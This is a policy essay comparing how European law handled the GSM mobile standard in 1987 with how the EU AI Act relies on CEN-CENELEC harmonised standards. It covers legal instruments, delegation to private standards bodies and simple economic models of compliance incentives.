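# The GSM mobile standard and the EU AI Act's harmonised standards compared

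## The two cases and the terms needed to compare them

GSM, the Global System for Mobile Communications, is the digital mobile phone standard that European countries agreed on in the late 1980s. It let a phone bought in one country work on a network in another, and it spread far beyond Europe. The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those with uses or in products that the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or medical devices. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and the EU relies on two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail.

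People who argue about the AI Act's harmonised standards often cite GSM as proof that Europe can mandate a standard and succeed. GSM's success is hard to dispute. *Our history*, published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, credits it with over 90% of the world market, though the same page gives three-quarters for 2005 and doesn't date the higher figure. In GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old*, Sir Christopher Gent, a former head of Vodafone, called GSM "the single most important agreement in the history of telecommunications". Gent is an interested party, and he was praising an agreement among network operators, not a mandate from Brussels, so it matters what exactly succeeded. The question here is whether the making of the AI standards resembles the making of GSM closely enough for GSM to count as evidence about them.

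### Two kinds of standard, and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a written specification that many makers can use repeatedly. Article 2 of the EU's standardisation regulation adds that a recognised standardisation body must have adopted the specification, and that it must be one "with which compliance is not compulsory". This applies even to "mandated" standards, because the mandate does not bind manufacturers. It is a standardisation request, a Commission decision that asks European standards bodies to write a list of standards for a law by set deadlines.

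A compatibility standard lets separately made products work together. For example, a printer from one company takes A4 paper from any other because they all use the same dimensions, though a slightly wider sheet would hold print just as well. A safety standard sets how carefully a product must be made or checked. One example is a limit on the gap between the bars of a baby's cot. A cot with narrow gaps protects the child in it even if no other manufacturer follows the limit.

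The two kinds also differ in what happens to a maker who ignores them. A printer company that abandoned A4 would lose its customers even if no law required A4. A cot company that spaced its bars too widely might save a little wood and lose no customers until there was an accident. Many standards do both jobs, and EU law does not separate them. A recital in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2012/1025*, a copy of the same standardisation regulation, lists quality, information and compatibility as benefits of standards in a single sentence.

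Five organisations come up repeatedly in the two cases. CEPT, the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, began the GSM work in 1982 by forming a group called Groupe Spécial Mobile. The group's task, according to Telefónica's *What is the GSMA?*, was "to design a pan-European mobile technology". GSM first stood for the group's name. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, was founded in 1988 and took over the GSM work in 1989.

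CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, CEN for general standards and CENELEC for electrotechnical ones. JTC 21 is their joint committee for artificial intelligence. It has existed since June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). It has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Individuals must join through their own country's standards body.

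EU law recognises ETSI, CEN and CENELEC as European standardisation organisations. ETSI inherited GSM, but the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to draft the AI Act standards, so ETSI is not drafting them.

### How EU product law has worked since 1985

This division of labour is older than the AI Act. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a scholarly article, points out that the Act draws on the EU's product safety rules, unlike the EU's other digital laws, such as its data protection regulation. The product safety rules follow a method that ministers approved in 1985 because they wanted to stop writing a separate and very technical directive for every product. The Council of the European Communities set out the method's four principles in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). The law states only the essential requirements that a product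 must meet, and standards bodies write the technical specifications. Those specifications stay voluntary, and national authorities must presume that a product made to them meets the essential requirements.

The fourth principle gives makers a reason to follow the standard even though it is voluntary. A product that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is taken to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A maker who doesn't follow the standard has to prove by some other means that the product satisfies the law.

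The ministers kept some control. Their resolution says that the essential requirements should be precise enough for a certification body to apply them directly, even where no standard exists. It also lets a member state challenge a standard as inadequate, and obliges it to act against a product that might endanger people, whatever documents accompany the product. In principle, then, the law can work without the standards. How well it does so in practice depends on how much the legal text conveys on its own.

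A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Citation in the Official Journal is a later step, in which the Commission publishes the standard's reference, and it is this step that gives the standard its legal effect. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, tells practitioners that a harmonised standard does not provide the presumption of conformity by itself. The Act's wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, supports this and limits the presumption to the extent that the cited standard covers the requirement in question.

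### A hiring tool on its way to the CE marking

Imagine a small software company in Ghent. Its program reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can ignore the ranking.

The company first has to find out whether its product is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a tool almost identical to the one from Ghent and classes it as high-risk, even if the recruiter has discretion, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only arranged the information from CVs in a searchable database would not be high-risk. The requirements apply to the ranking tool from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital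 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's summary, *High-risk AI systems*, lists requirements that include a risk management system, quality criteria for data, technical documentation and logging. For example, the provider (the Act's word for the company that puts the system on the market) must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to lead to discrimination. This duty includes no numbers. It leaves open whether the company should compare how often its tool shortlists men and women, whether it should do the same for age and disability, how large a gap is too large, and how many test CVs are needed to find one.

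A harmonised standard is meant to supply answers of this sort, although it may set only a procedure (choose a measure, justify it, record the results) and leave the threshold to the company. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, listed in its *General FAQ*, including risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 writes the drafts, and Commission officials attend its meetings but do not take part in the drafting. Each draft then goes through a round of comments and a vote before CEN and CENELEC publish it. In other sectors the Commission has hired consultants to judge whether a standard is fit for citation, but for the AI Act it decided to judge this itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard, and an annex shows which clause of the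 standard corresponds to which requirement of the Act.

Suppose that all this has happened for data quality and bias. The company can follow the standard and rely on the presumption, or use its own method and be ready to show that it meets the law. In both cases the company checks itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page places hiring tools under "internal control", with no notified body, which is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. This departs from the 1985 outline, under which a maker who did not use the standards needed an attestation from an independent body. It also differs from the Act's treatment of biometric systems, where a provider who has not fully applied the cited standards must bring in a notified body. The company in Ghent therefore faces no outside inspection under this procedure whether or not it follows the standard,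 but following it gives the company a definite answer on how much testing is enough and a stronger position if an authority later questions its compliance.

Internal control requires three checks, which are set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool in use match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the letters with which a maker declares that a product meets the applicable EU rules. Software has no casing to print them on, so the European Commission's *Article 48* page provides for a digital marking that users can easily reach through the tool's interface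 or a machine-readable code.

An authority may still investigate the company after the tool has been marked. If the company followed the cited standard, the authority must disprove conformity. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

### The two cases in brief

In the GSM case, engineers from European telephone administrations and companies wrote a compatibility standard for a network that did not yet exist. In the GSM memorandum of understanding of September 1987, network operators promised one another to build such networks by 1991. The memorandum had 15 first signatories, from 13 countries. European law played a smaller part than the usual account gives it. The Council directive of 1987 reserved radio spectrum for a common system, but it did not name GSM or ETSI and came after the main technical choice. The standard worked, operators built the networks, and countries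 outside Europe adopted the standard too.

In the AI case, the law set the requirements first, and the standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. They are mostly safety standards in a broad sense that includes protecting fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Following them is voluntary. The standards are late, and the EU has changed the law partly for that reason. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one cause of a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

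JTC 21's harmonised standards for the Act concern high-risk systems, so they cover only part of what people mean by AI safety. A standard for the data behind a hiring tool, for example, will contain little about the risk that a very capable general model helps a novice build a weapon or escapes its developers' control. The Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, the large models on which many different products run. The practical guide to those obligations is a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but only a cited harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Article 40 would allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, but the ones now in preparation are for high-risk systems. Any lessons GSM offers for JTC 21 therefore need further argument before they can be applied to the most advanced models.

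### Six points of comparison

"Europe set a standard" is too vague a description for comparing the two cases. Six narrower questions distinguish the factors that could have helped or hindered each one.

1. The legal instrument. What did European law order, and whom did it bind? A law can reserve a resource, oblige companies to meet a requirement, or attach a legal advantage to a voluntary document.

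2. The kind of standard. A compatibility standard gains value as others adopt it. A safety standard may cost its user money for the benefit of somebody else, such as a job applicant who never sees the software.

3. Who writes it. This covers the formal members of the committee and also the people who turn up, who pays for their time, and whether those who will live with the standard have a seat.

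4. What the writers gain. An engineer whose employer will sell equipment built to the standard has a reason to finish it. An expert whose employer will have to obey the standard may have a reason to weaken it or to take longer, and may equally want it done soon, because uncertainty is expensive too.

5. The order of law and standard. Engineers may settle the technical question first and lawmakers then clear a path for the result, or lawmakers may fix the duties and a date and leave the engineers to catch up.

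6. What happens if the standard is late. A delay can hold up a product launch, leave companies under a duty without the detail, or push legislators to move the date. The AI Act also has a fallback, which the European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out: under certain conditions the Commission may adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own that carry the same presumption, when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

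## What the laws say about GSM and about AI standards

Of the six points of comparison, the legal instrument is the easiest to check, because the texts are public and the main one, the GSM directive of 1987, has only five articles. The AI Act is far longer, but most of the relevant text is in two of its articles and one Commission decision.

### What the 1987 directive required

On 25 June 1987 the Council of the European Communities, where national ministers meet, adopted *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987). A directive obliges governments to achieve a result but lets them write the national rules for it. Article 1 required governments to ensure that by 1 January 1991 the radio bands 905–914 MHz and 950–959 MHz, or equivalent parts of a wider pair of bands, were "reserved exclusively" for a public pan-European digital mobile service. The bands are paired because a phone transmits in one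 and receives in the other.

The wider pair of bands ran from 890 to 915 MHz and from 935 to 960 MHz, so the firm obligation covered 18 MHz out of 50. For the rest, governments only had to prepare plans that would let the new service expand as commercial demand grew. Some countries were already using, or intended to use, parts of these bands for interim mobile systems and other radio services. The ministers thought the pan-European system could realistically have exclusive use of the whole range within ten years of January 1991.

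Article 3 defines the service that was to get this spectrum as a public cellular service provided in each member state "to a common specification". The service had to turn speech into binary digits before transmission, and a customer from one member state had to be able to use it in any other. That is the whole technical content of the directive, which doesn't settle how callers share a radio channel, how a phone identifies itself to a network or how speech is compressed. The names GSM and ETSI don't appear in it, and ETSI did not yet exist. CEPT appears only in the preamble, where it is named as the body that recommended the frequencies and as one of the bodies that approved a preparatory report.

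The directive bound only governments. They received notice of it on 26 June 1987 and had 18 months, until late December 1988, to bring the necessary national provisions into force, then another two years to clear the spectrum. The directive did not require operators to build networks or manufacturers to make phones. A government that cleared its bands on time would have met its obligation under Article 1 even if nobody used them.

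Reserving the bands exclusively for GSM still restricted companies. An operator could not, for example, use them for an improved analogue network. The law gave GSM a real advantage by keeping other systems out of those bands, but it did not order companies to adopt GSM.

### The recommendation that did mention GSM

On the same day the ministers adopted *Council Recommendation 87/371/EEC* (1987), which mentions CEPT's Groupe Spécial Mobile by name. Recommendations are not binding. The ministers directed this one mainly at the "telecommunications administrations", which they defined to include recognised private operators as well as the state telephone administrations.

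The recommendation covered much more than the directive. Its annex called for detailed specifications of the main interfaces by the end of 1987, including those between phone and base station and between base station and switching centre. Service was to start by 1991, reach major urban areas by 1993 and cover the main links between them by 1995. The system was to cost no more than existing mobile telephone systems in the 900 MHz band, and phones were preferably to cost less than existing ones once makers produced them in quantities above 100,000. Governments were to report to the Commission every year on progress and problems.

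According to the annex, the telecommunications administrations had established the "basis for the final choice" of the radio access method in May 1987, using the work of CEPT and its GSM group. The access method, which is how many callers share the available radio channels, was the main technical choice. The ministers backed this decision about a month later, when most of the detailed specification was still to be written.

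The directive was binding, but it reserved spectrum for an unnamed system. Support for the GSM work came in the recommendation, which had no binding force. People who say that the Community mandated GSM in 1987 are in effect combining the two texts. In a resolution of 14 December 1990, the Council noted "with satisfaction" the progress made under both, according to CORDIS's *Land-based public digital mobile cellular communications (GSM)*. The Council was using GSM's name by then, but a resolution of this kind creates no duties either.

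### Where European law did make GSM specifications compulsory

The one exception concerns handsets. In the 1980s a phone needed type approval: an authority had to test and approve the model before anyone could connect it to the public network. In 1987 the ministers expected an earlier directive on the mutual recognition of these approvals to lead to common conformity specifications for the new system. Council Directive 91/263/EEC later replaced that scheme with a stronger one. It allowed the Commission to turn European standards for terminal equipment into "common technical regulations", which makers had to meet.

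The Commission used this power for GSM in December 1993. Decision 94/11/EC covered the general requirements for attaching a phone to the network, and Decision 94/12/EC covered telephony. From then on, companies selling GSM phones in Europe had to meet these technical rules and could not substitute their own specifications.

This is the closest GSM came to being a legally mandated standard, and in one respect it was stricter than the AI Act, which lets providers choose how to comply. But the decisions only set requirements for how GSM phones had to work, without obliging anyone to make them. They also came nearly three years after the date for clearing the spectrum, so they can't explain why Europe settled on GSM.

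### How the band opened to other systems

The reservation lasted until 2009. By then operators wanted to use the 900 MHz band for UMTS, the third-generation system that followed GSM. Signals in this band travel further and penetrate buildings better than those at the higher frequencies UMTS was using, so an operator can cover a rural area with fewer base stations. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)762* (2008) called the existing directive "an obstacle to technological progress" and proposed opening the band to other systems.

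The Commission's description of the old law goes further than the law's own words. The Commission called the act "the GSM Directive" and wrote that member states had to reserve the whole of both wider bands for GSM. The 1987 text required plans for the whole of those bands and reserved them for a digital service with a common specification and roaming. UMTS could arguably have met that description too. But GSM had been the only system to do so for twenty years, so the distinction had presumably stopped mattering in Brussels. I suspect some of the belief in a GSM mandate comes from this way of describing the law.

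The amendment, Directive 2009/114/EC, ended GSM's exclusive rights. It gave governments until 9 May 2010 to open a slightly larger range, 880–915 MHz and 925–960 MHz, to GSM, UMTS and other systems able to coexist with GSM. It also added the first mentions of GSM and ETSI to the articles of *Council Directive 87/372/EEC*. The amended articles define a "GSM system" as a network that complies with the GSM standards published by ETSI, and they list two of those standards by number.

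### What a cited standard does under the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies to companies directly, without national laws to implement it. Providers of high-risk AI systems must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 whether or not a standard exists. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to whichever harmonised standards the Commission has cited, so a new edition of a standard can replace an old one without changing the Act. The GSM reservation was more rigid because only another directive could lift it.

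Article 40(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements of Section 2 and the obligations for general-purpose models. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. Read literally, then, Article 40(1) gives a provider no presumption that it complies with Article 17, even if it follows the quality management standard that the Commission has requested. But the European Union's Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together, so the legislators seem to think the presumption extends that far, or ought to. For the software company in Ghent the practical difference may be small, because an authority would find it awkward to fault a firm for following a quality standard that the Commission had accepted. The company's legal position on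 quality management would still be less certain than its position on data quality or logging.

The added paragraph also requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", more standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as makers of medical devices that contain AI. According to the preamble, the new standards should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited under the AI Act and the product laws, so they depend in part on the set that JTC 21 has yet to complete.

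How voluntary the standards are depends on the product. The Ghent company may check its own hiring tool whether or not it uses a harmonised standard. But some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product only if it has followed harmonised standards for that product. If such a product has high-risk AI, Article 43 as amended in 2026 lets the manufacturer keep this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Section 2. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor. The AI standards are still optional for this manufacturer, but not using them adds expense and delay, and it can't assess its own product until such standards or specifications exist. The 1987 directive gave companies no duties, so it offered them no comparable choice.

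### The requests to CEN and CENELEC

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, in Implementing Decision C(2023)3215. The two bodies accepted the request and began drafting while the AI Act was still a proposal that could change. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and in September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 and dated 23 June 2025, repealed the first request and replaced it with one based on the final Act. It kept the same ten subjects:

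1. risk management
2. the governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
10. conformity assessment

The Act also requires technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC are to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, rather than in a separate standard.

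Under the Commission's instructions, providers are to select suitable measures of accuracy, declare the levels their systems reach and measure them reliably, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission does not ask the committee to set a single pass mark, but the committee should add measures for particular kinds of system "where justified". Accuracy here means the ability to perform the intended task, and the Commission warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. These instructions suggest that the standard will set a procedure and leave the Ghent company largely to decide what level of error is acceptable.

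The Commission asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" and test methods, but only where applicable. It defines the state of the art as accepted good practice in the field, which need not include research that is still experimental. It also tells CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. They may use standards from ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, but only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

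It's hard to believe that anyone thought the deadline in the decision was realistic. CEN and CENELEC were to deliver everything, covering ten subjects, by 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after the Commission signed the request. They had up to two months to submit an updated work programme, so they could submit the plan on time about a week before the work was due. The Commission acknowledged in the same decision that the subject was complex and new.

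The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the postponed high-risk rules for hiring tools and similar uses start to apply on 2 December 2027. A harmonised standard is by definition written in response to a Commission request, so the Commission would presumably have to extend or renew the request for any drafts still unfinished when it expires.

A standardisation request does not oblige a private body to do the work, so CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse both requests. Under the 2025 decision, an earlier decision would continue to apply if they refused. The number given for that earlier decision belongs to one from 2019, apparently a mistake for the 2023 request.

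### Why the requests went to CEN and CENELEC, and what is left for ETSI

The Commission gives no reason in the 2025 decision for choosing CEN and CENELEC beyond continuity with the first request. One likely reason is that they already had a committee on the subject, JTC 21, which was almost two years old when that request came. Another may be membership. Companies, including European branches of foreign ones, can join ETSI directly, whereas experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies. The Commission might reasonably have preferred participation through national bodies for standards that touch on fundamental rights, but this is an inference from how the bodies work.

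ETSI, the organisation that inherited GSM, can influence the AI standards, but CEN and CENELEC decide what goes into them. They must take ETSI's work into account, where appropriate, on cybersecurity (including the security aspects of the other standards), specifications for particular sectors, and procedures for testing and validating high-risk systems. They must also try to set up suitable ways of cooperating with ETSI, and must report to the Commission on how they have used its work.

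This weakens one version of the GSM argument, in which Europe is simply asking the same institutions to repeat an earlier success.

### The fallback in Article 41

The Commission may adopt common specifications only under two conditions, which the European Commission's copy of Article 41 sets out, and both must hold.

The first condition is that the Commission has requested standards and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed its deadline, or produced standards that fall short on fundamental rights or do not comply with the request. The second condition is that the Commission has cited no harmonised standard covering the requirements in question and expects to cite none "within a reasonable period".

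The Digital Omnibus did not amend this article, so the original conditions still apply. The first appears to be met, since the deadline in the current request passed on 31 August 2025 and the EU's legislators were still describing standards as delayed in July 2026. The second depends on whether a citation is expected within a reasonable period. The Commission can hardly deny this when a draft is close to a vote, but denying it becomes easier to defend if the draft remains close to a vote for two years. The article doesn't specify a number of months, so the Commission has considerable discretion over when to stop waiting.

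To adopt the specifications, the Commission would have to inform the committee of national representatives that oversees EU standardisation, consult the AI Act's advisory forum and use a procedure in which member states vote. Once it cited a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it would have to repeal the overlapping specifications.

Common specifications, the fallback for harmonised standards, are also somewhat less voluntary. A provider that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. Under Article 40, a provider that ignores a harmonised standard has no such duty and only forgoes the presumption of conformity.

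Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) is wary of wider use of common specifications. Its policy brief *Common Specifications* accepts that late standards are costly for companies, which may have to pay for outside assessments instead. But it objects that nobody has explained how the Commission would draft common specifications, who would take part, or how they would relate to international standards. Standards committees include national delegations and representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests, and it's unclear whether common specifications would get similar scrutiny.

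I find the complaint persuasive as a reason to settle the procedure in advance, but less so as a reason to keep waiting, because a company with a legal duty but no technical guidance gains little from an inclusive process that has not finished. The brief's sharpest criticism is of a separate Commission proposal to extend common specifications to sixteen more laws without clearly requiring that harmonised standards be considered first. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) does not list the AI Act among the regulations to be amended. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a further proposal of October 2026 would clarify the use of common specifications more generally.

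The GSM texts of 1987 contain no equivalent provision. The Council did not give the Commission the power to write a specification if CEPT's engineers failed to agree. In that case, governments would have been reserving spectrum for a service that had no specification.

### The different route for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models can follow the voluntary code of practice. According to the preamble to the EU's Digital Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers may still rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

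A provider that follows an adequate code can cite it to show compliance, but this creates no presumption of compliance that an authority with doubts would have to overturn. This may make little difference in a friendly conversation with the regulator, but it would matter more in a contested case with a large fine at stake.

The Act had allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Because codes have a weaker effect, the legislators considered this power unnecessary and removed it in the Omnibus. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the relevant obligations, taking account of the opinion of a board of member state representatives, and publishes its assessment.

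Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications for general-purpose models, but only after it has requested standards for them. Its 2025 request concerns high-risk systems, such as hiring software, so a missed deadline for one of those standards would not allow the Commission to write specifications for the most advanced models under Article 41.

### Is "delegation" the right word?

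Critics of this system say that the EU has handed public power to private associations. Given the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, defenders cannot answer this criticism just by saying that the standards are voluntary.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, an Irish builder sued the supplier of stone that had caused a youth centre in Dublin to crack. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and so forms part of EU law. The Court did not make the standard compulsory, and it held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable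 quality under the contract of sale.

*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) concerned access to harmonised standards. Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell copies, so people could have to pay to read a text that is part of EU law and affects them. Two non-profit organisations asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission acknowledged this judgment in its 2025 request and noted that people may apply for access to the AI standards too.

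By treating standards as law, the judgment has made them easier for the public to read, but for now it has also made ISO and IEC texts harder to use as a basis for harmonised standards. Kommerskollegium reports that the Commission has received no harmonised standards based on those texts for citation since March 2024, while ISO and IEC are in litigation with the Commission over access. This affects AI because the request allows JTC 21 to build on ISO and IEC work.

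Critics argue that because the Act's duty on bias contains no numbers, someone has to decide how much testing is enough and how large a gap is too large, which is a judgement about fairness as much as about statistics. The people who draft the standard sit on a committee of private associations that no voter elected. Their text becomes part of EU law, shifts the burden of proof and decides, for some products, whether the maker needs an outside assessor, yet Parliament never votes on it. Critics can also cite *Meroni* (1958), because deciding how much discrimination is tolerable looks a lot like making policy. In that case the Court of Justice held that the institutions of the European Coal and Steel Community could give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers under supervision, but not broad discretion over policy.

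The European Commission controls the beginning and the end of the process. It decides what to request, after consulting interested parties and getting member states' approval. It also sends officials to JTC 21's meetings and will review each finished standard before citing it, and the Act's definitions prevail over the committee's. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission can withhold, restrict or withdraw its citation. In *James Elliott* the Court relied on this kind of control when it accepted that a private body's text could form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman, who has examined how the AI standards are being made, also treats them as part of the 1985 system.

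I think the reply is right about legal effect. CEN and CENELEC cannot give their own text the presumption of conformity, and without it the text is an ordinary voluntary standard. The reply is less convincing on content. The Commission can accept a draft, refuse it or restrict its effect, but it can't rewrite the clause on bias and cite the new version as a harmonised standard. A late refusal would also leave companies without a standard just as the law begins to apply, which must make officials reluctant to refuse a draft they find mediocre but usable. The legislators evidently foresaw some risk here, since they made insufficient attention to fundamental rights one of the grounds for adopting common specifications.

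So "delegation" is a fair word for the drafting of standards, including some value judgements that the Act leaves open. But the Commission keeps the power to give a standard legal effect, so the word is misleading when applied to that power.

By this measure, the GSM directive delegated more than the AI Act does. The ministers referred to "a common specification" and kept no power to inspect, approve or refuse it. Few people would call that a threat to democracy, partly because the specification was first written largely by public administrations and partly because choosing a radio access method has little to do with anybody's rights. The AI standards come with much more supervision, and they need it because a clause on bias affects people who had no part in writing it.

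### The two regimes side by side

| Instrument | Addressee | Binding force | Author of the technical text | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM: Directive 87/372/EEC | Member states | Binding: national rules within 18 months, first bands clear by 1 January 1991 | CEPT's GSM group, later ETSI | None in the directive |
| GSM: Recommendation 87/371/EEC | Mainly telecommunications administrations | None | CEPT's GSM group, later ETSI | None in the recommendation |
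| GSM handsets: Directive 91/263/EEC with Decisions 94/11/EC and 94/12/EC | Makers and sellers of GSM phones | Compulsory technical rules, adopted in December 1993 | ETSI, with the Commission making the rules compulsory | No alternative specification for the maker |
| AI Act: requirements for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in listed products | EU legislators, in general terms | The duties apply even without standards |
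| AI Act: harmonised standards under Article 40 | Providers that choose to use them | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity after citation | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Common specifications under Article 41, or the provider's own method |

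## What economic theory predicts for the two kinds of standard

European law did not oblige anyone to build a GSM network, and the AI Act does not oblige anyone to follow a harmonised standard. Whether companies follow a voluntary standard depends largely on what they gain by it. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly for compatibility standards. Their work helps explain why operators kept to GSM once they had agreed on it, but companies have different incentives to follow a safety standard.

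### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the example of the telephone, whose value to a household depends on how many others have joined the network. The effect can also be indirect. A buyer of a personal computer cares how many people own similar machines, because more owners attract more software.

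In their model, a customer is willing to pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, y is the number of people the customer expects on the same network, and v(y) is the value those people add. This added value rises with y, but by less and less. If two firms' products work together, y counts both firms' customers; otherwise it counts only the customers of the firm selling the product.

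Suppose one network has 9 million customers and another has 1 million. If the two become compatible, each customer of the small network can reach 9 million more people, but each customer of the large one can reach only 1 million more. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. In the mid-1980s no European country had a digital mobile network to protect, so this obstacle to a common standard was lower than it would have been ten years later.

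*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes two parts of a network effect: each new user benefits existing users and gives other people more reason to join. A compatibility standard spreads because of the second part. A safety standard can benefit many people without giving other companies a reason to follow it.

Mobile phones have weaker network effects than the telephone example suggests. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) points out that American subscribers could call one another even though their operators used incompatible digital systems, because the networks were interconnected. A common standard mainly added roaming, which lets people use their own phones on other networks, and larger production runs, which make handsets and network equipment cheaper.

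### Choosing between two systems

Suppose two countries must each choose between systems A and B. Manufacturers in Country 1 have worked on A, and those in Country 2 have worked on B.

| | Country 2 chooses A | Country 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 chooses A | Country 1 gets 5, Country 2 gets 4 | 2 each |
| Country 1 chooses B | 2 each | Country 1 gets 4, Country 2 gets 5 |

Each country would rather share the other's system than use its own alone, but it would prefer its own to become the shared standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) analyses a game of this form and traces the conflict to causes such as patents, a head start in design and the cost of replacing equipment already in use.

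Once both countries have chosen A, Country 1 would fall from 5 to 2 by switching alone, and Country 2 would fall from 4 to 2. Neither gains by leaving, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. The same is true if both have chosen B.

This result holds only if a mismatch yields less than 4. If interconnection were so good that mismatched countries got 4.5 each, Country 2 would abandon A. Law can instead make going alone less attractive, as the 1987 directive did by keeping other systems out of the reserved bands.

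Reaching the agreement is harder than keeping it. If the countries choose at the same time without talking, then in one equilibrium of the game each picks its own favourite 60% of the time. They then match only 48% of the time and get 3.2 each on average, which is less than the 4 either would get by accepting the other's system. Farrell and Klemperer warn that such calculations may be too pessimistic about coordination.

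Talking can remove the confusion, but the countries still disagree about which system should win. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and the chosen system will last until ten years from now. Country 2 gets 40 in total if it accepts A at once. If it holds out for three years at 2 a year and Country 1 then gives in, Country 2 gets 6 for those three years and 35 for the remaining seven, or 41 in total. Holding out is worthwhile if Country 2 expects to win within about three years, and Country 1 can reason in the same way. Three years of deadlock would reduce their joint total from 90 to 75.

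### When the benefit goes to outsiders

Suppose a provider earns 10 from an AI system if it takes no care to prevent harm to outsiders, such as the job applicants a hiring tool scores. Strict care costs the provider 3 and reduces the harm to outsiders by 5. Weak care costs 1 and reduces the harm by 1.

| Level of care | Provider's profit | Harm spared | Net benefit of the care to society |
|---|---|---|---|
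| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Without enforcement, a provider does best by taking no care, whatever other providers do. If all providers promised one another to take strict care, each could gain 3 by breaking the promise. By contrast, a country that broke the agreement on system A would lose 2 or 3.

Strict care pays better than no care only if the expected fine for carelessness is above 3. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. A fine of 16 with a 25% chance of detection gives an expected fine of 4, so a careless provider earns 6 on average and a strict one earns 7. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the expected fine falls to 1.6 and the careless provider earns more. For strict care to pay better at this fine, the authority must catch nearly one careless provider in five.

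Enforcement can deter providers from taking no care and still leave them better off taking weak care than strict care. A provider that has run a few tests and written a long report is harder to catch than one that has done nothing. If the authority recognises weak care as a breach only 10% of the time, a provider taking weak care earns 7.4 on average, slightly more than a strict one. The authority therefore has to be able to tell strict care from weak care that resembles it.

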